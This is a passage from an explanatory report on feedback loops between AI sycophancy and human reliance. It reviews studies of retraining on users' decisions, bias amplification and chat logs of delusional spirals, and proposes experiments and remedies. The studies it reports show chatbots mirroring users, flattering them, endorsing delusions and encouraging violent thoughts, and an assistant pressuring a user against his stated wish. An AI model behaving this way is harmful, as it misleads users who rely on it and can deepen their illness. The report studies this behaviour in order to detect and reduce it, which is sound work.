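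The public record has become less informative since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes the default models that ChatGPT received in August 2026, has results on emotional reliance but no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it. An employer whose assistant runs on one of these models can't learn from the document whether an update has changed how the assistant mirrors users, and newer models still give way to persistent users.

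### When the next AI learns from people's decisions

Besides training a model on what people approve of, a company can train it to copy what they decide. Many do this because the right answer is expensive or slow to obtain. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare company that trains an AI on doctors' diagnoses. The doctors are sometimes wrong, and once the company introduces the AI, their diagnoses partly reflect its advice. The company then trains the next AI on those diagnoses.

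In Sühr and colleagues' model, a company releases one AI per period. Its staff see each case with the AI's answer and then give their own. The company trains the next AI to match the staff's answers, and Sühr and colleagues assume it does so perfectly. They measure an answer's quality by its *utility*, which increases as the answer gets closer to the true one. The company can't observe utility because it doesn't know the true answers.

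The *collaborative characteristic function* gives the quality of people's decisions for each level of AI quality. If an AI of quality *u* leads to decisions of quality *u* + δ, people have improved on it when δ is positive and made it worse when δ is negative. Because the next AI copies the decisions,

quality of next AI = u + δ

On a graph of decision quality (vertical) against AI quality (horizontal), the AI's quality rises from one version to the next wherever the curve is above the diagonal and falls wherever it is below. It stops changing where the curve meets the diagonal, because people's decisions are then exactly as good as the AI's. If the curve is continuous, there is at least one such point, and there may be several at very different levels of quality.

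The company cannot tell a good stable point from a bad one, because it judges each AI by how well it matches the staff's decisions, and the match is perfect at every stable point. Sühr and colleagues conclude that companies should spend money on checking the human decisions themselves.

Suppose the curve is 0.4 + 0.5*u*, where 1 is a perfect answer. An AI of quality 0.60 leads to decisions of quality 0.70, so the next AI has quality 0.70 and leads to decisions of 0.75. An AI of quality 0.95 leads to decisions of 0.875, and the next version is worse than the last. The curve meets the diagonal at 0.80, and each new version halves the distance to that point, whether it starts above or below. The table compares this with a steeper curve, −0.35 + 1.5*u*, which meets the diagonal at 0.70:

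| AI version | Gentle curve, from 0.60 | Gentle curve, from 0.95 | Steep curve, from 0.72 | Steep curve, from 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.950 | 0.720 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.875 | 0.730 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.838 | 0.745 | 0.655 |
| 4 | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.768 | 0.633 |

With the gentle curve, the fall from 0.95 slows and stops. With the steep one, a small difference from 0.70 grows by half each time, so an AI that starts slightly below that level gets worse faster and faster. The loop gain of retraining is the slope of the curve where it crosses the diagonal, and a self-reinforcing decline requires that slope to be above 1. Sühr and colleagues use "downward spiral" for any path on which quality keeps falling, including the gentle kind, so an employer who sees a decline over several versions doesn't yet have proof that it is self-reinforcing.

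The formula for joint accuracy also gives a gradual decline. With the same figures as before (70% for the analyst alone, 80% for the AI and a switch in 80% of disagreements), an AI that copied their joint decisions would be right 78% of the time, the next one 76.4%, and later ones would approach 70%. If the assistant also mirrored the analyst 60% of the time, accuracy would fall to 73.2% after one round and 71.0% after two. The bank's AI would gradually lose its advantage over the staff, even though the analysts' habits had stayed the same and the loop gain was below 1. The loop gain could exceed 1 if people's own skill depended on the AI, for instance if new analysts learned the job from its memos.

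### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues looked for the curve in an online experiment that 1,408 people in the UK completed. They excluded 119 who had reloaded pages or used the browser's back button, and analysed the other 1,289. Each participant solved ten knapsack problems. For each problem, they had three minutes to choose from 18 items with different weights and values, packing as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution exactly, so the researchers could score every answer as a percentage of the maximum value.

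Some participants worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six AIs, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%. People with the weakest AI scored 89.4%, far above its 72%. A comparable group without AI scored slightly higher, at 90.9%, but that difference could be due to chance. People with the best AI scored about half a point above its 92%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sühr and colleagues therefore estimate a stable point near 92% of the maximum.

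The slope is more informative about a vicious circle than the stable point is. The best AI scored about 20 points higher in quality than the weakest, but the quality of people's decisions rose by only about 3 points, so the average slope was around 0.16. A poor first AI would therefore have done little lasting damage. If each new version copied people's decisions perfectly, AI quality would rise from 72% to 89% in the next version and to about 92% in the one after.

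Participants sometimes submitted their own solution even though the screen showed that the AI's was worth more. Always submitting the better solution would have raised the whole curve, most of all with the best AIs.

Bonuses made no difference to how well people did without AI. They scored between 88.6% and 90% whether they received no bonus or 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%. Adding a quiz to make sure that people understood the bonus didn't change this. Sühr and colleagues did not vary the bonus for people who had AI help, so the experiment doesn't show whether paying staff for accuracy would make them judge an assistant's advice more carefully.

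No AI in the experiment learned from participants' decisions. To save money, the researchers trained all six on optimal solutions and inferred how a series of versions would develop. They also tested no AI better than 92%, so they couldn't see whether people would make a near-perfect one worse. Participants in the knapsack task immediately saw the value of each solution. The analyst has no such number for her draft, so her curve could look different.

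### How training can enlarge a shared bias

A real model doesn't copy its training data perfectly. It can do better than the people it learned from if their mistakes are scattered, because it learns the pattern and averages them out. It can do worse if those people share a bias. For example, if people call 53% of very ambiguous pictures sad and 47% happy, and nothing in the pictures explains which is which, a model trained to match as many of their answers as possible should call every picture sad.

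Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested such a loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 people. One group judged whether arrays of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They called 53% of the arrays sad, although the set was balanced. An AI trained on their answers called 65% of them sad. New participants then judged the arrays, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. Over time, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's also shifted towards sad.

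Other participants, who saw answers from people instead, switched in only about 11% of disagreements, and their own judgements didn't become significantly more biased. Glickman and Sharot traced the difference to two causes. The AI was more biased than the people it had learned from, and participants gave more weight to an answer when they believed it came from an AI. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, the answers had less influence, but still more than a real person's answers.

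The same process can improve judgement. In another task, participants estimated how many of the dots on a screen were moving in a particular direction. Those who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate, while those who worked with a biased one picked up its bias and underestimated how much it had influenced them. So if an employer finds that an assistant is changing how staff think, the change may be helping them.

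The experiments cover one pass of the loop, from people to AI and back to people. Glickman and Sharot did not train another AI on the answers of the people whose judgement had shifted, so they did not measure whether the bias would keep growing or settle. The AI's answers also did not depend on what each participant had said, so it was not mirroring them.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues argue that repeatedly training AI on users' beliefs can lock a whole population into a false belief. They get the product in their lock-in condition, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1, by tracing how confidence changes around the loop.

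Each user tells the AI a belief and how certain they are of it. The AI multiplies each user's certainty by λ₁, its trust in a user, and adds up the results for all *N* − 1 users. It sends the total back to every user, who multiplies it by λ₂, their trust in the AI, and adds the result to what they know from their own observations. Each round trip therefore multiplies the certainty already in circulation by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is 1.1, that certainty grows more than a hundredfold in 50 round trips, while evidence from new observations accumulates only at a steady rate.

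To see whether something similar happens when beliefs are expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano play people with opinions on questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had read and summarised all their opinions, and then revised their own views. On all four questions, initially divided opinions converged near one end of the scale. These simulations show that a group can lose its diversity of opinion when it treats a summary of its own views as an authority. But the researchers told the simulated people to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence, the main thing that protects real groups from this loss.

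Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted concepts from users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas and measured how far apart they were. Their main test covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

If people and models were narrowing each other's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It did among users of GPT-4, but it rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend should also turn downwards when a new version arrives, because newer versions have learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, it did at all three version changes in the data, though some other measures showed no significant drop at the last one. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them,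 all six measures pointed downwards, but only two significantly.

These results only weakly support a loop. A new version that has learned nothing from users can still change what they use a chatbot for, and that change would produce the same turn in the trend. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the drops occurred. Diversity is also a poor proxy for accuracy. If every analyst in a bank stopped believing something false, their opinions would become less diverse and their decisions would improve.

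### Developers who respond to checking

In the retraining models so far, developers mechanically pass users' approval, decisions or beliefs to the next version. Developers can also choose how much to spend on quality, and that choice may depend on whether anyone would notice the difference. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this choice with evolutionary game theory, in which people copy strategies that have earned others more. It defines trust as checking less often, which is a behaviour closer to reliance than to an attitude.

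In each of ten rounds, a developer supplies either safe AI, which costs more to make, or unsafe AI, which carries a penalty. Some users always use the product without checking it, some never use it, and some check every round and stop using it if it proves unsafe. Two other types of user start by checking every round. One type checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row, and the other does so after three unsafe rounds, once they have given up on the product.

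Suppose a developer earns 4 each time someone uses its product, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.1, as in the paper's simulations of large populations. From users who never check, the developer earns 3.5 per round with safe AI and 3.9 with unsafe AI. Users who check every round leave unsafe AI after the first, so the developer earns 3.9 once and then nothing, an average of 0.39 per round. If all users were of these two types, unsafe AI would be more profitable only when more than about 89% of them never checked. A small minority of careful users can therefore protect everyone else, provided they leave when they find a problem. If the analyst notices mirroring but keeps her subscription, she gives the developer no reason to fix it.

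Users also have a reason to stop checking. While developers supply safe AI, checking takes time and finds nothing, so people who don't check do slightly better and others copy them. In the simulations, the outcome depended on the burden of checking. When it was low, developers settled on safe AI. When it was 0.5, or an eighth of the benefit of using safe AI, the population went through cycles in which users relaxed, developers cut safety, users grew vigilant again and safety recovered. When it was 1, users mostly stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe AI, and people gave up using it.

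This changes if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. Safe AI then yields the higher payoff even when nobody checks, and a state in which everyone uses it is stable. Bashir and colleagues favour combining meaningful penalties with low-cost checking. They chose the payoffs themselves and did not fit the model to data, so it is useful for showing how the incentives interact, but its figures aren't forecasts.

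In those simulations, users eventually left because unsafe AI did them more harm than good. An assistant that mirrors its user is different, because it can still save her hours of work. In the equations, if a faulty product still leaves users better off than having no product, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of fixing the fault, there is a stable state in which everyone uses the product, nobody checks it and developers don't fix it. The analyst's assistant calculates ratios correctly and writes a clear memo, so she is likely to keep using it even if it never tells her that she is wrong.

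## Testing for a vicious circle against ordinary learning

The bank can see from its logs that the analyst accepts more of the assistant's answers every quarter, but it can't see why. She and the assistant would agree more often whether it had begun to mirror her or had become more accurate. To tell a vicious circle from ordinary learning, the bank has to change one part of the system and see how the rest changes.

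### Where the predictions differ

Four changes should have different effects under the two accounts:

| Change | Ordinary learning | Vicious circle |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant agrees more often but is no more reliable when it disagrees | Staff who see outcomes switch to its answer as often as before | Staff switch more often |
| Staff stop seeing outcomes | Reliance becomes less accurate, then settles | Reliance and mirroring keep rising while joint accuracy falls |
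| The assistant stops adapting to its users | Reliance keeps moving towards the warranted level | Reliance stops growing |
| Mirroring rises for a while, then returns to its old level | Reliance returns too | Reliance may stay high |

Some results would fit both a vicious circle and ordinary learning. People who can't see outcomes have good reason to treat agreement as a sign of competence, so a rise in their reliance could be ordinary learning from a misleading signal. Outcome feedback should reduce excessive reliance under either account. A return to normal reliance after a period of high mirroring doesn't rule out a loop, because a loop with a gain below 1 also settles down.

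### What people learn when they see outcomes

Several experiments have tested the first two changes with assistants that didn't adapt. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people knew nothing about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. The effect changed once they saw the model's overall record. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) tested whether agreement increases reliance and whether outcome feedback weakens that effect. Agreement had only a limited influence on reliance, but it made people more confident in their predictions when they didn't see outcomes.

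People can also treat agreement within a single AI system as confirmation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants relied more on an AI when the parts of its advice based on different kinds of data agreed, even though this agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right.

The clearest evidence on feedback comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. During the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth tested how much this record affected the AI's influence. When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, they followed an AI with a perfect record 67% of the time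 and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two AIs were equally persuasive.

In the first two experiments, the early questions included two that each participant had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong. An AI that was always right and an AI that was always wrong therefore each agreed with them on two of the four. Agreement gave participants no clue to the AI's accuracy, and without feedback they had little else to judge it by. The experiments show that people can learn about accuracy when agreement is held constant, but don't show what people do when agreement rises without a rise in accuracy.

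Reliance in these experiments started high and fell only when participants saw evidence that the AI was wrong. If office staff behave the same way, ordinary learning will often reduce reliance, and a rise over several quarters will need another explanation. But the evidence comes from five short conversations, and the participants in the first experiment were psychology students. Staff who started out sceptical could still come to rely on the AI more through ordinary learning.

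### The two-by-two experiment

A bank could test this more fully by extending the switching test on old loan files to several months. Researchers would randomly assign each analyst an assistant that mirrors or one that doesn't, and would separately randomize whether the analyst sees if each loan was repaid. In their dot-counting task, Pescetelli and Yeung similarly gave feedback to only half the participants, who heard a tone after each wrong final decision.

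For the first month, the researchers would control mirroring directly. Both assistants would run on the same model. One would see only the accounts, while the other would also receive the analyst's verdict on a random 60% of files, with an instruction to support it. If analysts are right 70% of the time and the model's independent answers are right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the assistants would agree with them on 62% and 85% of files. When either assistant disagreed, it would be right 63% of the time:

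(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The design needs both assistants to be right in the same share of disagreements, because that share determines whether switching to the assistant's answer improves the analyst's accuracy. Matching the assistants on overall accuracy instead would bias the test. Mirroring lowers the assistant's overall accuracy to 74%, so the researchers would have to weaken the independent one to match. It would then be right in only 55% of disagreements, and a sensible analyst would switch to its answers less often. The researchers would see what looked like an effect of agreement on reliance, although the difference in accuracy had caused it.

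Analysts with the mirroring assistant would also see fewer disagreements, about 15 per 100 files instead of 38, so those who saw outcomes would need more files to learn how reliable its disagreements were. The trial should continue until both groups have seen enough disagreements, so that this difference in experience is not mistaken for a difference in attitude.

After the first month, the mirroring assistant would begin keeping notes on its user, and its mirroring could change. Each week, the researchers would copy the notes into a separate version of the assistant and run the opinion-shift test there, without disturbing the analyst. They would then look for these patterns:

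| Assistant | Outcomes shown? | Ordinary learning | Vicious circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the accounts | Yes | Reliance settles near the warranted level | The same, since the assistant can't mirror |
| Sees only the accounts | No | Reliance settles, perhaps at the wrong level | The same |
| Mirrors and keeps notes | Yes | Reliance settles near the warranted level | Reliance and mirroring grow slowly or not at all |
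| Mirrors and keeps notes | No | Reliance rises with agreement, then levels off | Reliance and mirroring keep raising each other, and joint accuracy falls |

Three of the four groups would look similar whether the cause was a vicious circle or ordinary learning. Most of the evidence would come from the group in the last row, especially after the first month. While the researchers held mirroring at 60%, reliance could rise to a new level but would then level off. If reliance kept growing after the assistant began keeping notes, and mirroring grew too, that would suggest a loop.

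The trial would have to be fairly large. If analysts' switching rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, it would need about 100 analysts in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them at the usual 5% threshold. To have the same chance of detecting that feedback reduces the effect of mirroring by 10 points, it would need about 200 in each of the four groups, or 800 in total. Few banks could enrol that many, so several employers might have to run the trial together.

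### Replies written for someone else

Reliance might also grow because analysts get used to the assistant or like its prose. To check this, another group would receive the replies that the mirroring assistant wrote for colleagues working on the same files, with any mention of the colleague's opinion removed. These replies would have the same accuracy, tone and length, and would change in the same way over the months, but they wouldn't adapt to the person reading them, like the randomly erring bot in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

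If reliance climbed as steeply in this group as among the colleagues, responsiveness to the user couldn't be the cause. If it levelled off in this group but kept climbing among the colleagues, the model link would probably be contributing. The researchers should compare the change in reliance, because the starting levels may differ for a good reason. A reply that repeats a colleague's mistake is no more likely to be right when it contradicts the reader, so these replies would be right in only about 55% of disagreements. Agreement would fall from 85% to about 60%, or by somewhat less if the same files mislead everyone.

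This comparison cuts the link from the analyst to the assistant, so to find out whether reliance itself increases mirroring, the researchers would have to vary reliance. They could randomly assign some analysts to check every draft against an outside source and correct the assistant's notes, while others worked as they liked. If the assistant's opinion-shift scores rose equally fast in both groups, its notes would be building up regardless of reliance, and there would be no vicious circle. If the scores rose faster where analysts checked less, the difference would give an estimate of *d*, the strength of the model link in the two-variable equations.

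### Raising and lowering mirroring

A test for hysteresis would need new participants, since those from the earlier stages would bring habits with them. The researchers would raise mirroring in steps from 10% to 60% for one group and then lower it in the same steps, while keeping it at 10% throughout for the other. Both groups would finish with identical assistants, so a remaining difference in reliance would come from their histories. Comparing the first group only with its own starting level would be less informative, because its reliance could have risen for unrelated reasons.

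The lower steps have to last until the difference between the groups has stopped shrinking. In the two-variable illustration, a rise in reliance halves in 1.4 months if researchers hold mirroring at its usual level. If mirroring can respond and the loop gain is 0.6, halving takes about 11 months, even though the system has only one stable point. Reliance would still be high at the end of a three-month trial, and researchers could mistake a slow return for a permanent change.

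A lasting difference could also come from lost skill, so the researchers should test analysts without the assistant before and after. Even if there were no lasting difference, there could still be a loop with only one stable point, as in Biswas's simulations.

### Dropouts, harder files and updates

Average reliance can rise because sceptical users leave, even if nobody comes to rely on the assistant more. Suppose 50 analysts follow the assistant in 80% of disagreements and another 50 follow it in 40%, for an average of 60%. If half of the sceptical group stops using it, the average among the remaining users rises to 67%. Agreeable chatbots may make this more likely, because people who enjoy them stay and people who find them useless leave. The researchers should keep testing everyone they originally assigned, including those who stop using the assistant, and compare each person's later results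 with their own earlier ones.

Analysts can also rely on the AI more for harder files with good reason, since they make more mistakes on them and gain more from help. Giving everyone the same files in random order would keep differences in difficulty from looking like a trend. A model update could also change mirroring overnight, as the GPT-4o update did. If the researchers can't keep the same version throughout, they should run a fixed opinion-shift test every week, with no user notes. This would let them separate changes in the product from changes in what it has stored about its users.

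Questionnaires about trust have a different problem, which is that people often give the same answer after seeing new evidence. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) re-examined 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the estimate didn't change. On average, estimates moved about half as far as a standard Bayesian calculation implied, but those that changed moved by close to the full amount.

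An unchanged trust rating may mean that the person learned nothing, but it may also mean that they rounded away a small change or got tired of moving the slider. Biswas and colleagues therefore caution against treating unchanged ratings as proof that people haven't learned. Switching behaviour is the better measure for testing the loop. Researchers who also collect trust ratings should report how often the ratings change separately from how much they change.

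### Nineteen people with delusions

The most direct evidence of influence in both directions comes from conversations that went badly wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* uses logs from 19 people. Some responded to a survey between September 2025 and January 2026 because they felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contained 4,761 conversations, and most of those whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o. Nine people had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient. One person died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

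More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy. The definition was broad enough to include summarising what the user had said, which a good listener also does. But 37.5% of messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Users expressed thoughts of violence against others in 82 messages, and the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in about a third of cases.

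Conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. The logs can't show whether affection keeps people talking or whether people who are already deeply involved are more likely to express it.

Mehta and colleagues used 390,447 messages from these logs to estimate four paths of influence, two between the user and the chatbot and two from each speaker to their own later messages. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. For a user's message, the equation is

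log-odds = baseline + 1.25 × influence from the chatbot + 1.01 × influence from the user's own messages

The chatbot's equation has the same form. Each influence grows when a new delusional message arrives and fades with every turn:

new influence = e^−λ × (old influence + number of new delusional messages)

The half-life is ln 2 / λ, counted in turns of the speaker being influenced. The coefficients alone are misleading because some influences fade considerably before the next message. The table therefore also shows how much one delusional message multiplies the odds that the influenced speaker's next message is delusional, calculated from the average estimates:

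| Path | Coefficient | Half-life in turns | Effect on the next message's odds | Average influence in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |

Users had the strongest immediate effect, but it almost disappeared within three turns. Their influence was usually weak because they endorsed delusions in only 15.3% of their messages, compared with 28.6% for chatbots. The chatbot's influence on itself lasted long enough to accumulate. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot message would be delusional, and in about a quarter of chatbot messages it raised them more than sevenfold.

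A test of mirroring that always starts a new conversation would miss how the chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. To test for this, researchers could insert a delusional reply into the conversation history and measure how quickly the chatbot recovers.

To test whether the chatbot influenced the user, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second model without the chatbot-to-user path. This model had three fewer parameters: the path's average strength, how much that strength varied between people, and how quickly the influence faded. The log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits, fell from −128,699 to −130,193. Twice the difference gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on 3 degrees of freedom. If the path had no predictive value, a statistic above 7.8 would occur about 5% of the time.

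This is overwhelming evidence that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, but the statistic is so large partly because the sample includes 180,921 user messages. On average, the fuller model gave the observed label of each of these messages a probability only about 0.8% higher, in relative terms. The average influence of 0.38 is a better guide to the size of the effect. If the model is right about the cause, the chatbot's earlier messages made the odds of delusion about 1.5 times as high as they would otherwise have been.

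### Would the users have followed the same course anyway?

Mehta and colleagues cite a rival account in which the user's delusions would have developed in much the same way without the chatbot's encouragement. New technologies have often supplied the content of delusions without causing them. In 1919, psychiatrists were describing patients who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients built delusions around radio and television. Even a reply that endorses a delusion may do no more harm than the alternatives, because directly contradicting a delusion often fails.

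The likelihood-ratio test result is evidence against the simplest version of this account, in which the chatbot only echoes the user and its messages add nothing to the prediction. The test is based on *Granger causality*, which means that one series of events improves predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past can provide. The first series can improve those predictions without causing the second.

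Suppose a user who is becoming ill hints that strangers are sending her signals, and the labelling model marks her message as not delusional. The chatbot endorses the hint, and her next message states the belief outright. In the labelled data, an ordinary user message is followed by a delusional reply and then a delusional user message, so the statistical model attributes the change to the chatbot. But her illness could have produced the same next message whatever the chatbot had said. The chatbot's reply helped predict that message because it responded to a sign of illness that the label missed.

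The labelling model made enough mistakes to matter. Of the user messages it marked as delusional, a majority of three human raters judged only about two-thirds to be delusional, and it missed about a fifth of the messages that the majority did judge delusional. The statistical model treated every label as correct. It also reset all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so it couldn't follow a loop that built up over weeks through memory or habit.

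An experiment could separate the chatbot's effect from the illness, but deliberately deepening someone's delusions would be unethical. Randomly reducing the chatbot's encouragement would raise fewer objections. A developer with a less sycophantic model ready could release it to a random half of users a few weeks early, then compare how often the two groups' later messages showed signs of delusion. If the rival account were right and the illness would have run the same course anyway, the two groups would show these signs about equally often, even though the new model encouraged them less.

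Dohnány and colleagues avoided the ethical problem by simulating the user. In every conversation, the user began by saying that their team hadn't invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. The researchers paired simulated users of varying paranoia with six chatbot personalities, which ranged from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran each pairing ten times, for 300 conversations in all. Another copy of the same model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. After adjustment for each speaker's own earlier ratings, the chatbot's ratings predicted the user's next rating with a coefficient of 0.374, and the user's ratings predicted the chatbot's next rating with a coefficient of 0.450.

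Dohnány and colleagues present their simulation as a proof of concept. GPT-4o-mini played the user, the chatbot and the judge, so the same learned patterns of paranoid conversation could have shaped all three roles. The researchers also set the chatbot's personality at the start, assuming that such behaviour might develop during long use. The simulation can therefore show what happens once a chatbot reinforces paranoia, but not whether a user's trust would lead an ordinary chatbot to start doing so.

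### From delusions to ordinary decisions

We can't tell from these 19 people how often a flattering chatbot leads to delusions, because the researchers excluded logs with no apparent sign of delusion. Even if every chatbot in the sample flattered its user, millions of other people may have received similar flattery and come to no harm. The estimates also don't transfer easily to an analyst at work. Her belief that a retailer is financially sound is plausible, her colleagues can question it, and the retailer will eventually repay the loan or default.

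Evidence from a much broader sample points against a vicious circle. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, AI advice weakened people's initial leanings, on average, in moral, strategic and factual decisions. Making the AI more sycophantic reduced this benefit, but people who used AI more often outside the experiment benefited more. If frequent use usually started a vicious circle, one might expect those people to be the most likely to have their leanings reinforced.

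That comparison isn't decisive. People who handle AI advice well may use it more, and the experiment didn't follow anyone as an assistant adapted to them. The two sets of findings are compatible if most people benefit from somewhat sycophantic advice while a small number enter a damaging loop. An average effect across 1,500 people could easily hide that small group, and a sample chosen for delusions includes only people from it.

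### Drift that can't be reversed

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) makes a stronger claim about ordinary use. *Alignment drift* is a gradual change in which an assistant's replies depend less on the user's current message and more on its history with the user, while still seeming helpful. In Yao's example, a worn-out employee tells an assistant that he doesn't want to write a report that night. The assistant knows from earlier conversations that he fears losing his job, and keeps pressing him until he gives in.

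Drift can therefore look like the opposite of mirroring, because this assistant overrides what its user has just said. An opinion-shift test that changes only the current message could show less mirroring as the assistant drifts. To detect both, researchers would also have to vary the stored history, for instance by giving the assistant notes that favour one verdict and a message that favours the other.

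Yao proposes studying drift in three stages:

1. One person uses one system, to establish how drift develops without other influences.
2. One person uses several systems, to see whether comparing their answers slows drift or whether the person gradually settles on a favourite.
3. Many people use many systems, to see whether individual drift spreads, cancels out or creates new patterns in the group.

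Studying one person before a large group is sensible, because a group effect would be hard to interpret without knowing what happens to one person. But the proposal is only an outline. It doesn't specify a control group or a measure of drift, or separate a change in the assistant from a change in the user. Adding the two-by-two design to the one-person stage would address much of this.

Yao also argues that drift can slow down but never reverse while the interaction continues and nobody clears the history, because corrected mistakes stay in the context and keep influencing later replies. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper, which accepts that early corrections can reduce the degree of drift. The hysteresis test could check the claim if half of the group kept their assistant's notes when mirroring came down and the other half had them cleared. A fall in drift among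 those who kept the notes would refute it. Yao describes the framework as based on observation and says no controlled experiment has tested it.

### The experiments nobody has run

None of the experiments described here varied how much people relied on an assistant and measured whether it then mirrored them more. None crossed mirroring with outcome feedback while letting the assistant adapt for weeks, compared real users with people who received someone else's replies, or raised and lowered mirroring to look for hysteresis.

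The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose chatbot kept no memory between conversations, is close to half of one such experiment. A repeat could add questions with known answers and a second group whose chatbot kept its memory. If the rate at which users switched to the chatbot's wrong answers levelled off in the group without memory, but kept rising in the group with memory along with the chatbot's opinion-shift scores, that would be the first experimental sign of a vicious circle in ordinary users.

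## Breaking the loop

An employer doesn't have to wait for those experiments, because most remedies for a vicious circle would improve decisions even if there were no circle. In the two-variable illustration, the loop gain is *bd*/*ac*, so halving the strength of either link lowers a gain of 1.2 to 0.6, and small disturbances stop growing. Weakening a link doesn't remove existing mirroring or restore checking habits that staff have lost.

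### Withholding the user's opinion

The most direct way to weaken the model link is to get the assistant's answer before it has the user's opinion. The analyst would give it the accounts and the news, ask an open question and save the answer before mentioning her own view. She would also have to switch off its memory, which may contain her earlier verdicts. She should still include facts that only she knows, such as how busy the stores were, but not her conclusion.

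In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared how sycophantically models respond to questions and to assertions. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into ten matching assertions, some plain and some beginning "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while sycophancy in replies to the assertions was 24 percentage points higher.

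The researchers then had a model rewrite the assertions as questions. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, replies scored 1.13 with no remedy and 0.51 with an instruction not to be sycophantic. The score was 0.16 when the same model rewrote the assertion and answered it, and −0.55 when a separate model answered after seeing only the question. Leaving the opinion out reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. But the questions had no clear right answers, and two of the models tested also did the scoring, so the experiment doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

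*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, compared having the AI give its diagnosis before the clinicians and after them. Clinicians scored 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when the AI went first and 6.8 points higher when it went second, but the difference between the two wasn't significant. However, The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that when the AI went second, it often mirrored the clinicians despite an instruction to reason independently. Letting the AI go first prevents this, but then the clinician may follow the AI. It is safest for each to answer without seeing the other's view.

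The main drawback is that the analyst can't think aloud with the assistant from the start. The method fails if her opinion still reaches the assistant through the documents she picks. To check for this, the bank could have an optimist and a pessimist prepare requests about the same company and see whether each answer leans toward the requester's view. The saved answer matters more than anything the assistant writes after she objects, since models sometimes abandon correct answers under pressure.

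### Instructions and training against mirroring

A company might prefer to add "do not be sycophantic" to the assistant's instructions, which takes one line. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tried this on six models with contested yes-or-no questions. After each question, the user hinted at one answer or the other. Their score compares the two cases:

S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the user favours yes / share of "yes" answers when the user favours no)

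A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, and 1 means the model said "yes" ten times as often when the user favoured it. The plain instruction helped some models but made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. It also helped least when users sounded certain, which is when sycophancy was strongest.

A longer prompt with ten worked examples was more effective. In each example, the model noted what the user's hint suggested, considered the opposite hint, and worked out what it would answer with no hint. When users sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02, which means it went from saying "yes" about 25 times as often to saying it almost equally often. However, this method makes answers slower.

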